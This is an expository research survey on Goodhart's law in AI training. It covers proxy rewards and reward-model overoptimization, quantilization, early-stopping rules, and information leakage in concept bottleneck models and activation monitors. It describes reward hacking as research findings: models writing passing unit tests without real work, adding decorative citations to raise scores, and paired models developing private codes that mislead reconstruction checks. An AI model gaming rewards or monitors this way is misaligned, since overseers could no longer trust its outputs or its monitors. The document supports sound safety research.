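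The extremal variant is easier to catch in its other form, where the score is a simplification that fits well only in the ordinary range. Suppose the concept equals $M - 0.05M^3$ at every score $M$. It is 0.95 at a score of 1, 1.6 at 2, 1.65 at 3 and 0.8 at 4, so it also rises and then falls. But about 11 of 500 randomly chosen answers score above 2, and for each of these the concept is at least 0.4 below the score. A developer who plots labels against scores can see the curve start to bend and estimate where it will turn down if it keeps following the same formula.

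### Why a break can look sharp or smooth

The failure in the threshold example looks smooth when plotted against the logarithm of the number of answers. The chance that the winner passes 3 rises from 16% to 84% as the number of answers grows about tenfold, from about 130 to about 1,360.

The model's answers can cross the same threshold over a much shorter stretch of training. Suppose training has already made the answers more alike, so that their scores have a standard deviation of only 0.2, and each further step raises the average score by 0.01, starting from zero. The share of answers scoring above 3 then rises from 16% to 84% between steps 280 and 320. A developer who tests every 200 steps sees the average concept value fall from 2 at step 200 to −7 at step 400.

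Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this difference in pace for language models optimized against reward models. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the KL divergence from the starting model grew roughly as the square of the number of steps, while for the best of $n$ answers it grew roughly as $\log n$. Shifting the average of a standard normal distribution by $\mu$ produces a KL divergence of $\mu^2/2$ nats, so growth with the square of the steps fits an average that moves at a steady rate. The average for the best of $n$ samples rises more and more slowly as $n$ grows. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how much different methods have optimized. The two methods looked more alike in plots of true quality against the score being optimized. In the threshold example, the break in such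 a plot is at 3 for both methods.

Greater capability can also change how a model responds to a faulty reward. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) varied factors such as model size and training time in four environments with faulty rewards. In some cases, behaviour changed qualitatively at a capability threshold, and the true reward dropped sharply.

### Selecting less hard

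Demski and Garrabrant describe *quantilization*, a way to limit the damage in which the developer picks at random from the top fraction $f$ of answers instead of taking the single best. If the score overestimates the concept by an average of $c$ across all the starting model's answers, it overestimates the concept in the picked answer by at most $c/f$ on average, because in the worst case all of the overestimation is in the top fraction.

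The threshold example is close to that worst case. The average overestimate is only 0.0042, all of it from answers above 3. Among the top 1% of answers, the average overestimate is therefore 0.42, and the average concept value is 2.24, slightly better than picking the best of 100. Picking from the top 0.1% raises the limit on the average overestimate to 4.2, and the average concept value falls to −0.67. Demski and Garrabrant warn that lowering the fraction seems to improve performance until the method fails, possibly suddenly. The guarantee also depends on knowing $c$. A developer who estimates it from 500 randomly chosen answers has an even chance of seeing no overestimate and concluding that any fraction is safe.

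### Why true reward rises and then falls

The threshold example assumes a boundary without explaining why one would exist. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically how true reward can rise and then fall even though its relation to the proxy reward never changes.

The model is an agent that moves among a finite number of states by taking actions. Its *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. The policy's *occupancy measure*, $\eta$, lists how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later steps given less weight. The expected reward, $\eta \cdot R$, is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. The expected values of the true reward $R_0$ and the proxy reward $R_1$ are therefore both linear functions of $\eta$, and each has a fixed direction of steepest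 increase. The possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to policies that never act at random.

In a two-dimensional version with invented numbers, the agent starts at the origin. The proxy increases fastest in the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ and the true reward in the direction $(-0.28, 0.96)$, and the angle between them is about 53°. No policy can go above a wall at height 1.

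Training on the proxy first moves the agent along $(0.6, 0.8)$. Each unit of distance adds 1 to the proxy and 0.6 to the true reward. After 1.25 units the agent reaches the wall and can go no higher, but it can still gain proxy reward by sliding right. Each unit along the wall adds 0.6 to the proxy and subtracts 0.28 from the true reward. After two units of sliding, the proxy has risen from 1.25 to 2.45, while the true reward has fallen from 0.75 to 0.19.

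The true reward rises at a steady rate up to the wall, so measuring it gives no warning. At the wall it immediately starts to fall, but at a steady rate, which is less dangerous than a sudden drop if the developer keeps measuring the true reward. In the running example, the model might first remove the baseless claims it can recognize, as the developers want. Once those are gone, the only way left to lower the "unsupported claim" score may be to hedge sound claims until they convey little.

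The true reward can keep rising along a wall, and this is more likely when the angle between the two rewards is small. Karwowski and colleagues trained agents in small artificial environments, such as grids and random networks of states, with proxies at varying distances from the true reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 runs. More distant proxies tended to produce larger falls and earlier peaks. The number of states made no significant difference, though the largest environments had only a few hundred states.

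They also found an abrupt change that does not depend on the amount of training. In an example with two states and two actions, slightly increasing the angle between the proxy and true rewards moved the fully trained policy to a different corner of the polytope. Training with two slightly different probes could therefore produce very different models.

### An early-stopping rule and its cost

In the two-dimensional example, the proxy itself contains a clue. Its gain per unit of distance fell from 1 to 0.6 at the wall. Karwowski and colleagues turn this clue into a rule. Suppose the developer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most $\theta$. Training should stop before the first step from policy $\pi_i$ to policy $\pi_{i+1}$ for which

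$$\frac{J_{R_1}(\pi_{i+1}) - J_{R_1}(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta^{\pi_{i+1}} - \eta^{\pi_i} \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert M_\tau R_1 \rVert.$$

The left side is the gain in expected proxy reward, $J_{R_1}$, per unit of distance between occupancy measures. The right side includes $M_\tau R_1$, the part of the proxy reward that points in directions a policy can move, which has length 1 in the example. The right side is 0.8 when $\theta$ is 53°, so the rule stops training at the wall. With $\theta$ at 30°, it is 0.5 and training continues, because sliding along the wall would increase every true reward within 30° of the proxy.

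The researchers prove that a step fails this test exactly when at least one possible true reward within the angle would fall. On the path of steepest ascent, the proxy's rate of gain never increases, so the rule also stops at the policy whose worst-case true reward is highest along that path. In their experiments, the rule prevented a fall in true reward in every run.

The rule's drawback is that it stops training based on the worst true reward the angle allows, even if the actual one would have kept rising. On average, this lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward, depending on the environment. Losses varied widely. In the random environments, the mean loss was about 10%, but the median was only about 0.1%. If the true angle is larger than the developer thinks, the guarantee no longer holds, and the result can be as bad as training without the rule.

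Applying the rule to a concept activation raises further problems. The geometry requires a fixed reward for each action in each state. A probe with a frozen reader meets that condition, but a probe on the activations of the model being trained does not. A language model also has a state for every possible unfinished text, which is too many to compute the distances exactly. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating occupancy measures from samples, but they say this may be resource-intensive and noisy. They also suggest estimating the angle from a few costly judgements of the true reward, such as expert labels.

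*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) comes to a similar view of restraint from a more general model. It argues that a sufficiently capable agent maximizing a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. But for any amount of information, some proxy improves on present performance if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. This establishes only that a suitable proxy and limit exist, and a developer still has to find them.

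### Scores that share a cause with the concept

The causal variant can occur without unusual answers or walls. A causal diagram has an arrow from one quantity to another if changing the first would change the second. In a diagram for a score that measures support, the care that goes into an answer might have one arrow to how well supported its claims are and another to its writing style, because careful answers tend to contain citations and exact figures. Support and style each have an arrow to the score. There is no arrow from style to support, so adding decorative citations raises the score without improving support. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) gives an example from software. Unit tests are a symptom of good code and not a cause of it, so a language model asked to add tests can write passing ones without the work that usually accompanies them.

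A linear version makes the difference between selection and intervention exact. Let care $C$ and two noise terms $u$ and $v$ be independent standard normal variables, with

$$G = C + u, \qquad S = C + v, \qquad M = G + S,$$

where $G$ is support, $S$ is style and $M$ is the score. The score has variance 6, and its covariance with support is 3. Answers that score $m$ therefore have an average support of $m/2$. If the developer draws 100 answers and keeps the best, the winner's average score is 6.14 and its average support is 3.07. Even a score based on style alone would help, because stylish answers are more often careful ones. The winner by style has an average support of 1.77.

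Changing an answer is different from choosing one:

| How the score rises by 1 | Change in support |
|---|---|
| Choosing a higher-scoring answer from those that exist | +0.5 on average |
| Taking more care | +0.5 |
| Improving the support directly | +1 |
| Changing the style directly | 0 |

### The cheapest lever

Training can raise the score in any of these ways, and it favours those that raise it most for a given change in the weights. Suppose that raising one weight by 1 adds only 0.1 to care, because checking facts is hard to learn, while raising another by 1 adds 1 to style alone. Care affects the score through both support and style, so the first weight changes the score by 0.2 per unit and the second by 1. Gradient ascent moves each weight in proportion to its effect on the score, so a step of size $s$ raises support by $0.02s$ and the score by $1.04s$.

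From the first step, support therefore gains about 2% of what the score gains, compared with 50% under selection. If the ease of changing care and style were swapped, the figure would be almost 50%. The correlations in the labelled answers are the same in both cases, so the answers can't be used to tell the cases apart.

In this linear model, the 2% stays constant, so the gap between score and support widens steadily. A short training pilot would therefore predict the results of longer training well, but a pilot that only selects among existing answers would overestimate the support gained for the same rise in score by a factor of 25.

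The failure can also start late. If the model can easily remove only a few hundred baseless claims, training may remove those first and then change the style. In that case, true support rises and then levels off, much as it might at one of Karwowski and colleagues' walls. Style also replaced correctness in an arithmetic experiment that rewarded concept scores.

In principle, a KL penalty helps here. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* explains that the exact optimum under such a penalty multiplies the probability of each existing answer by an exponential function of its score. In the linear example, this raises support by half as much as the score, just as selection does, because stylish but careless answers are rare under the starting model and remain heavily penalized. But this result assumes perfect optimization over whole answers. Actual training changes weights step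 by step, and the first steps can still favour style.

The cheapest route to a high score isn't always a bad one. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, studied people who change their own features in response to a decision rule. In their example, a feature $X$ causes the true value, and the true value in turn causes a second feature $Z$. The rule uses only $Z$, so it looks like an invitation to cheat. But the outcome depends on what it costs to change the two features together:

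| Cost of changing $X$ and $Z$ together | Change in the true value |
|---|---|
| Less than the separate costs combined (cost interaction −0.75) | +0.75 |
| Equal to the separate costs combined (0) | 0 |
| More than the separate costs combined (+0.75) | −0.75 |

The rule and the causal diagram are the same in all three rows. In the running example, if checking its claims makes it easier for a model to write accurate citations, even a reward for citations could improve support. Miller and colleagues prove that designing a rule that reliably encourages improvement requires solving a causal inference problem, so a developer can't design one from correlations alone.

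In the model from *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), people near a fixed threshold prefer manipulation, which takes less effort but may fail, to improvement, which takes more effort but has a certain result. Moving the threshold changes where people switch between the two, but the overall pattern depends on how much effort each takes and how well it works. If the same holds for a gate on a model's answers, tightening the gate would change which answers the model games without removing the incentive to game them.

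### Causal changes that affect a monitor

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three places where an intervention can break the relation between proxy and goal. All three can affect a monitor even if no one trains on it.

Intervening on a shared cause can improve the model while making a monitor useless. Suppose later training makes every answer equally careful. In the linear example, $C$ is then constant, and the correlation between a score based on style alone and support falls from 0.5 to zero. The answers may be better supported than before, but the score no longer helps identify the least supported ones.

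An intervention can also affect an intermediary, something on the path from the concept to the score. For a probe, the intermediary is the model's internal encoding of support. Representational drift is therefore a causal failure of this kind, and a frozen reader prevents it.

Manheim and Garrabrant's third case is direct manipulation of the proxy, such as adding citations, which a frozen reader doesn't prevent.

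### Telling an extremal failure from a causal one

The models differ in when the failure starts and in which pilot would reveal it.

| Model | When the failure starts | How it develops | What an early test would find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score that fits only the ordinary range | At once, but slightly | Gradually | The beginning of a curve |
| Threshold at a score of 3 | On passing the threshold | Abruptly by score and often by training step; smoothly by log of samples | Usually nothing |
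| Polytope with walls | At a wall | A sudden change of slope, then a steady decline | Steady improvement, until the proxy's gains slow |
| Style as the cheapest lever | At the first training step | Steadily | A shortfall in a training pilot, but not in a selection pilot |
| Support as the cheapest lever, until it runs out | When it runs out | A sudden levelling off | Steady improvement |

A plot of true value against training steps often doesn't show what caused a failure, because a causal failure looks like an extremal one if it starts late and like ordinary noise if it starts immediately. Gao and colleagues say that in their experiments causal Goodhart would have behaved much like regressional Goodhart.

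Comparing answers with the same score is more informative. The developer matches answers from the starting and trained models by score, within the range that the annotators covered, and has both sets labelled. In the linear example, suppose training on the style lever has raised the average score to 3. At that score, the starting model's answers have an average support of 1.5, and the trained model's have about 0.06. In the threshold example, matched answers have the same concept value whichever model wrote them, which is 2 at a score of 2 and −2 at a score of 3.5. A gap between the two sets at ordinary scores therefore suggests a causal failure. If the sets agree at ordinary scores and the answers fail only at higher ones, that suggests an extremal failure.

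The comparison can mislead if the trained model's answers have ordinary scores but are unusual in another way, such as being ten times as long as any labelled answer. Gao and colleagues use answer length to illustrate both the extremal and causal variants. In the extremal variant, longer answers are better within the range of the training data, but the benefit stops somewhere beyond that range. In the causal variant, informative answers happen to be long, but lengthening an answer never improves it.

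A developer can distinguish these two versions by editing ordinary answers. The developer changes one feature of each answer, such as its length or its citations, while keeping the claims the same, then records the new score and asks annotators to judge the edited answer without seeing the original. If the score rises but the judgement doesn't, training could use that feature from the first step to raise the score without improving the answers. If both rise, the developer can make larger changes until the judgement stops rising, which is the boundary for that feature. The test requires no training, but it covers only the features the developer thinks to edit.

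## Experiments on models trained to carry named concepts

Researchers can run controlled tests of these ideas on concept bottleneck models. The training data include the true value of every concept, so they can compare each activation with the concept it is named after. A single weight in the loss sets how strongly the final task can push activations to carry other information. These experiments often find leakage, in which activations carry information beyond their named concepts, even when concept accuracy and task accuracy look perfect.

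### How the final task changes an activation

Koh and colleagues tried three ways of training the concept stage $g$ and the final stage $f$. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, write them out as follows, where $x$ is the input, $c$ the true concepts and $y$ the correct label:

| Training | What the concept stage minimizes | What the final stage minimizes |
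|---|---|---|
| Independent | $L_C(g(x), c)$ | $L_Y(f(c), y)$ |
| Sequential | $L_C(g(x), c)$ | $L_Y(f(g(x)), y)$, with $g$ fixed |
| Joint | $L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + \lambda L_C(g(x), c)$ | The same combined loss |

In independent training the final stage learns from the true concepts and meets the predicted ones only later. In sequential training it learns from the predicted ones. Only in joint training does an error in the final answer change the concept stage. Writing $\hat c_j$ for the activation of concept $j$, the slope that training follows is

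$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat c_j} = \frac{\partial L_Y}{\partial \hat c_j} + \lambda\,\frac{\partial L_C}{\partial \hat c_j}.$$

The first term favours any change in the activation that helps the final stage, whether or not it is related to the concept.

An example with invented numbers shows how little such a change can raise the concept loss. Suppose that half the images of black-winged birds show crows, half show ravens, and no other concept separates the two. If the "black wings" activation is 0.99 for all of them, the final stage can only guess the species, and its loss is $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats per image. If the activation is 0.99 for crows and 0.97 for ravens, the average concept loss rises by only 0.010 nats. A final stage that magnifies this difference until it gives the correct species a probability of 95% reduces its own loss by 0.64 nats. The second arrangement therefore has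 a lower joint training loss for any $\lambda$ below about 63. Concept accuracy stays the same because both activations are above 0.5.

A higher $\lambda$ favours a smaller gap, but larger weights in the final stage can compensate. With a gap of 0.02, the final stage needs a weight of about 300 to predict with 95% confidence, and training may never reach that weight. Many bottlenecks, however, pass on the *logit*, the raw score before the model converts it to a probability. The logits for 0.99 and 0.97 are 4.60 and 3.48, so a weight of about 5 is enough.

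### Telling odd from even with no usable concepts

Activations can carry extra information even without pressure from the final task. In 2021 Margeloiu and colleagues found this leakage in jointly trained models, and Mahinpei and colleagues then found it in sequentially trained ones, where the final task doesn't affect how the concept stage is trained. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) describe the sequential experiment and run their own version of it in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*.

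In one experiment, a model decides whether a handwritten digit is odd or even using a bottleneck with just two concepts, "this is a 3" and "this is a 4". The researchers delete every 3 and 4 from the training and test images, so the concept stage learns to output values near zero for both concepts. The final stage learns to predict odd or even from those two outputs. If the outputs carried only the information their names describe, the predictions should be right half the time. Mahinpei and colleagues reported an accuracy of about 0.69. Lockhart and colleagues got 0.673, which fell to 0.505 when they rounded each activation to 0 or 1 before passing it to the final stage.

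With the 3s and 4s put back, the named concepts do help. These two digits make up about a fifth of the images, so a model that classifies them correctly and guesses the rest scores $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.6$. The rounded activations scored 0.596 and the unrounded ones 0.642.

Lockhart and colleagues explain the effect with points on a plane. Four clusters have centres at heights $-2$, $-1$, $1$ and $2$. The concept is present in the upper two, while the label alternates from one cluster to the next, so knowing the concept is no help in predicting the label. Suppose the concept stage multiplies height by 3 and squashes the result:

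| Height of cluster | Concept | Label | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | Absent | 0 | 0.002 |
| −1 | Absent | 1 | 0.047 |
| 1 | Present | 0 | 0.953 |
| 2 | Present | 1 | 0.998 |

The activation always indicates the concept correctly, but it also preserves the order of the clusters, which reveals the label. In the actual experiment, a final stage that looks up the nearest known examples reached an accuracy of 0.856, compared with 0.495 after rounding. A final stage that applies a single cut-off to the activation could classify at most three of the four clusters correctly. The effect of leakage therefore depends partly on what information the final stage can use.

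Rounding can discard useful information, because an activation near 0.5 can reflect real uncertainty about whether a concept is present. Lockhart and colleagues built a data set in which the concept is impossible to determine for every example with one label and easy to determine for the others. Rounded activations gave an accuracy of only 0.519 there. To fix this, they run the concept stage many times with randomly chosen neurons switched off, round each result, and average the votes. Activations of 0.002 and 0.047 now look the same, since nearly every vote is "absent", while uncertain cases still get mixed votes. Accuracy on the uncertain data set rose to 0.952, and on the digits without 3s and 4s it stayed at 0.502. Averaging the unrounded activations over the same random runs didn't work, as it gave an accuracy of 0.649 on the digits.

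Researchers disagree about whether rounding removes leakage completely. Lockhart and colleagues say it does, and Parisini and colleagues say that "hard" models have none by definition. But Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, cite Mahinpei and colleagues for a weaker leak through rounded concepts. The disagreement is partly about terms, because Parisini and colleagues call a model hard only if it is also trained independently. The final stage of such a model learns from true concepts, so it cannot learn to exploit the concept stage's mistakes. A final stage trained on rounded predictions can, if certain mistakes tend to occur with certain labels.

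### Three measures of leakage

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage by comparing two amounts of *mutual information*, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For concept $i$, their concepts-task leakage score is

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right),$$

where $H(y)$ is the total uncertainty about the label. It is the share of that uncertainty which the activation removes and the true concept doesn't. Among the crows and ravens above, the true concept removes none of it and the activation removes all of it, so the score is 1. A second score, for interconcept leakage, makes a similar comparison for what one activation gives away about another.

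Makonnen and colleagues instead ask what the activations add for someone who already knows all the true concepts:

$$I(y; \hat c \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat c, c).$$

They estimate it by training one classifier on the true concepts alone and another on both the true concepts and the activations, then comparing the two losses.

The two measures can disagree. Suppose a label has four classes, one for each combination of two independent yes-or-no properties, and an activation named after the first property actually follows the second. Each property removes one bit of uncertainty about the label, so the CTL score is zero even though the name is completely wrong. Makonnen and colleagues' measure gives one bit, but it also counts calibrated uncertainty as leakage. In Lockhart and colleagues' doubtful data set, a perfectly calibrated activation would be near 0.5 for one label and near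 0 or 1 for the other, so it would reveal the label even though it represents the named concept accurately.

Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, use a more practical score. They sort the $k$ concepts by how strongly the true values correlate with the label, weakest first. For each $\ell$ from 1 to $k$, they train one simple classifier on the first $\ell$ true concepts and another on the first $\ell$ activations. The gap between the two is the difference in their F1 scores, a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms. Then

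$$\mathrm{LEAK} = \frac{1}{kZ}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\max(\mathrm{gap}_\ell, 0),$$

where $Z$ scales the maximum to 1. A classifier working from the least relevant concepts ought to do badly, so one that does well must be using something other than what the names mean.

They applied it to models whose concept labels came from vision-language models, which match images with text and are much cheaper than human annotators. The following results compare expert labels with similarity scores from one such model, CLIP:

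| Data set | Source of concept labels | Concept quality | Label F1 | LEAK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic 3D shapes | Experts | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| | CLIP | 0.31 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| Celebrity faces | Experts | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| | CLIP | 0.41 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Birds | Experts | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| | CLIP | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.01 |

The models with CLIP labels predicted the final label about as well as the others, from far worse concepts. On the faces, where the task was to predict gender from 39 other attributes, labels from two other vision-language models gave LEAK scores of 0.92 and 0.99. (The researchers describe the concept-quality figure as an AUROC, but values this far below 0.5 would mean that the activations ranked images backwards, so the comparison between models is safer than the absolute numbers.)

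The last row shows a weakness of LEAK, which is almost zero even though the activations barely match their names and still support good predictions. Like CTL, LEAK counts only information beyond what the true concept would have supplied, so an activation can carry the wrong information without raising the score if it carries no more than the true concept would. A developer who wants to know whether the activation named "unsupported claim" tracks unsupported claims needs the concept's accuracy as well as a leakage score, because either can look good while the other is bad.

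### How leakage changes with the design

Leakage matters in practice when someone tries to correct the model. In a *concept intervention*, a person replaces a predicted activation with the true value, and the final stage recomputes its answer. A radiologist might tell the model that a bone spur is present. If the final stage was relying on extra information in the activation, the correction wipes that information out. Parisini and colleagues replaced every activation with its true value and compared the resulting accuracy with that of a final stage trained on true concepts from the start. The loss can be large in models that otherwise look identical:

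| Data set | Activation type and $\lambda$ | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | Accuracy lost under full intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D shapes | Probability, 0.1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| | Probability, 0.01 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.674 |
| 2D shapes | Logit, 5 | 0.993 | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| | Logit, 0.5 | 0.992 | 0.965 | 0.139 |
| Invented tabular data | Probability, 5 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.000 |
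| | Logit, 5 | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.301 |

In the second row, giving the model only correct concepts cuts its accuracy by two thirds. Across eight data sets, the CTL score's correlation with this drop ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, so the score is useful as a warning but does not predict the drop precisely.

The weight on the concept loss, $\lambda$, has the clearest effect. Koh and colleagues had already noticed that models with a low $\lambda$ respond badly to interventions, and Parisini and colleagues confirmed that leakage falls as $\lambda$ rises. Leakage levels off at a minimum above zero that depends on the type of model and is higher for logits than for probabilities, as the crow and raven arithmetic would suggest. Above a $\lambda$ of about 10, only three training runs in five on the tabular data reached 90% task accuracy, and leakage on the 3D shapes rose again to well above its minimum.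 Makonnen and colleagues also found that leakage fell steadily as $\lambda$ rose in a preliminary experiment on synthetic data.

Leakage tends to increase when the concept set leaves out information the task needs. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy. The right treatment depends on whether the cancer has spread, which no local concept records, so training can encode that information in the "tumour grade" activation. When they removed some of the concepts from five data sets and trained at three values of $\lambda$, leakage rose in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Task accuracy stayed about the same with a low $\lambda$, because the leaked information made up for the missing concepts, but fell with a high $\lambda$. Makonnen and colleagues also measured more leakage with 50 concepts than with 200, but they built those activations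 from a formula to test their measure, so the result is weak evidence about what training does.

The final stage can cause leakage by being too simple. Parisini and colleagues gave models a linear final stage and changed the task so that the label depended on combinations of concepts. The concept stage then did some of the combining itself, and leakage rose in 7 of 9 comparisons. A high $\lambda$ usually couldn't prevent it. Developers often choose a linear final stage because people can read its weights, but here it makes the concepts harder to trust. A more flexible final stage avoids this cause of leakage but can extract information that a linear one would miss, as in the four clusters, so no capacity for the final stage is safe in every case.

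The change with $\lambda$ looks gradual in the measurements so far, but the tested values were 2 to 10 times apart, and the first two rows of the table show a model going from no loss under intervention to a severe one within a single tenfold step. A developer who watched only concept accuracy and task accuracy would see no change. These experiments also vary the balance of the loss but not the amount of training. Parisini and colleagues trained every jointly trained model for the same 200 passes through the data, so their results don't show whether leakage builds up steadily during training or appears at some point partway through.

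### The case for allowing some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Concept lists are nearly always incomplete in practice, and a model confined to an incomplete list will be inaccurate. He proposes that leakage is *benign* when two conditions hold. The extra information must cover what the concepts lack, and each concept must have its own part of the representation, so that an intervention changes that part and leaves the rest alone. If $R$ is the extra part, the first condition is

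$$I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C).$$

To encourage this, he adds a term to the training loss that equals the error in the final answer when every concept has its true value:

$$L_{\mathrm{int}} = \mathbb{E}\left[L_Y\big(f(g(x \mid C := c)),\, y\big)\right].$$

The final stage thus practises on corrected concepts during training, and independent training is the limiting case in which it practises on nothing else.

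In his main example, models classify birds into 200 species using 22 of the usual 112 attributes. One model has 500 unlabelled activations besides the 22 named ones, so it has ample room to carry other information. Trained with the extra loss term, it identified the species correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model. The two had almost the same concept AUROC (0.937 and 0.939), and interventions improved the model with the extra activations more. Without the extra term, interventions had almost no effect on large models of this kind.

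This is good evidence that leakage doesn't always ruin interventions, but weaker evidence that leakage was necessary. Parisini and colleagues found that a final stage given the true values of 22 bird attributes reaches an accuracy of 83.6%. If Espinosa Zarlenga's simpler final stage could do nearly as well, much of the shortfall at 47.6% comes from wrongly predicted attributes rather than missing ones.

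Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that the leaky model uses its concepts much as a clean one does. For each species, he lists the five activations with the largest weights in each model, and on average 4.3 of the five match. Two independently trained models with different random starts share 4.5, while a leaky model without the extra loss term shares only 2.0 with an independently trained one. But 500 small weights can together outweigh five large ones, and the gap in accuracy would be hard to explain if the small weights contributed nothing. He replies that when a clean model's concept list is incomplete, its concepts also explain its answers only partly, and the model is less accurate.

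Another of his experiments suggests that successful interventions are a less reliable test of what a neuron means. He trained an ordinary network without a concept loss, chose 22 of its neurons, and set them to the true concept values while computing the extra loss term. The network then responded well to interventions, though the neurons' own activations matched their concepts with an average AUROC of only 0.81. The final stage had learned how to react when someone sets the neurons, which doesn't require their own activations to be accurate. A monitor needs that accuracy because it reads the activations without setting them.

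Parisini and colleagues raise a related doubt about *concept embedding models*, which represent each concept by a pair of vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent", and mix the two according to the predicted probability. An intervention replaces the mix with one of the two vectors. On two of five data sets, the vector that matched the truth carried more information about the final label than the other vector did. Correcting a concept can therefore improve the answer partly by supplying this extra information. In these models, raising $\lambda$ improved the concepts but increased leakage between them.

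The effect of correcting a concept therefore depends on where the model stores the extra information. The correction leaves that information intact if it is in separate unlabelled activations, but destroys it if a single number holds both it and the concept. On a task with only 9 of 85 animal attributes, Espinosa Zarlenga's jointly trained models of this second kind, even with his extra loss term, started out more accurate than independently trained ones but lost accuracy as he corrected their concepts. He also accepts that leakage can severely weaken interventions when new data differ from the training data, and that it can make spurious shortcuts easier to learn. He regards shortcuts as a general problem of neural networks and doesn't try to answer that objection.

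### Training a language model to stay readable

Most of this work uses small classifiers, with exceptions such as Steerling-8B, a language model with named concepts built in. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, takes a different approach for language models, which leaves the model free to send information past the named concepts. His method, RECAP, attaches small linear predictors to one layer during training and minimizes

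$$L_{\mathrm{LM}}(\theta) + w\,L_\phi(h(\theta), y),$$

where the first term is the ordinary loss for predicting text, $h$ is the layer's activations, and $y$ now stands for facts about the input that the layer should keep readable. The formula resembles the joint loss for a bottleneck, with $w$ in the role of $\lambda$. But the model's output doesn't have to pass through the predictors, so the text loss has much less reason to load extra information onto them.

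Dingeto developed the method after finding a form of leakage in *natural-language autoencoders*. These pair a model that describes an activation in words with a second model that rebuilds the activation from the description, and a good reconstruction is supposed to show that the description is faithful. He trained such pairs on invented stories and marketplace scenes, where he knew the true content of every activation. In all five runs of standard training, the pair developed private codes, which were false statements that the second model relied on. As in a jointly trained bottleneck, the two models had learned together to use words in a way that differed from their meaning. When he substituted a second model trained separately, the share of coded statements that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true statements kept their effect.

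The RECAP predictors also train together with the model, so they could develop a convention of their own. Dingeto therefore fits new probes to the finished model instead of relying on the predictors' accuracy. On the invented texts, the new probes identified the chosen facts perfectly, and the model's text loss rose by only 0.001 nats. Newly trained describers then stated those facts correctly almost every time, without using private codes.

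Dingeto next trained Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, to keep the presence of particular words readable. With 512 words, the predictors' loss fell as intended, but a new probe could not detect the words. Each word was rare, so the predictors had reached a low loss by always predicting "absent". If a word occurs in one case out of 500, a constant prediction of 0.002 has an average loss of 0.014 nats, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss, but gives no information about which cases contain the word. Dingeto fixed this by giving present and absent cases equal total weight, which makes a constant prediction no better than a coin toss. New probes then reached AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.99 on all 512 words, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 in a model without RECAP.

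How much text loss rises depends on how much the developer wants to keep readable. For 64 words at a low weight, loss rose by 0.010 nats, which is within the range of chance. For 512 words at ten times that weight, it rose by 0.14 to 0.20 nats, so the model gives the correct next piece of text a probability about 13% to 18% lower than before.

Dingeto also checked whether the readings could expose false descriptions. An independent probe ranked true statements above false ones with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without RECAP. He then had an adversary rewrite the descriptions to include lies while still scoring well on reconstruction. The probe's AUROC was 0.95 on these, while the probe on the model without RECAP fell to 0.51. The adversary could change only the descriptions, not the activations the probe reads, so the experiment didn't test the probe against inputs designed to fool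 it. Making a fact readable in the activations also doesn't guarantee that a description will state it correctly. On Pythia-160M, newly trained describers stated the chosen content correctly only 44% to 46% of the time with RECAP, though they almost never did without it.

RECAP has a narrower aim than a bottleneck, since it keeps a fact available for a probe to find but doesn't require the model to use that fact or rely on it alone. Dingeto's targets are also easy to check automatically. With a label such as "unsupported claim", the model would be trained on all the faults in the annotations, and new probes fitted to the same labels couldn't reveal them.

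### Which variant leakage belongs to

Leakage in a jointly trained bottleneck is closest to causal Goodhart. The activation and the concept agree in the labelled data, but training on the final task then changes the activation in ways unrelated to the concept. For example, the activation for a raven's black wings drops from 0.99 to 0.97 even though the wings are just as black.

Goodhart's law fits this case loosely in one respect, because nobody is trying to push the activation up. The model uses it to carry a message for the final task, and a useful message may need a lower value as often as a higher one. Someone who checks only whether the activation is above or below 0.5 may see no failure, since it still indicates the concept while carrying other information. The failure matters when a monitor depends on the exact value, as does a gate that holds back every answer scoring above 0.3.

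The digit experiment fits Goodhart's law less well. Sequential training does not push the concept stage to encode whether a digit is odd or even, so the extra information was already in the activations before the final stage was trained. The activations were faulty measures from the start, like the lie detectors that had learned to detect compliance, and optimizing the final stage only exploits that fault.

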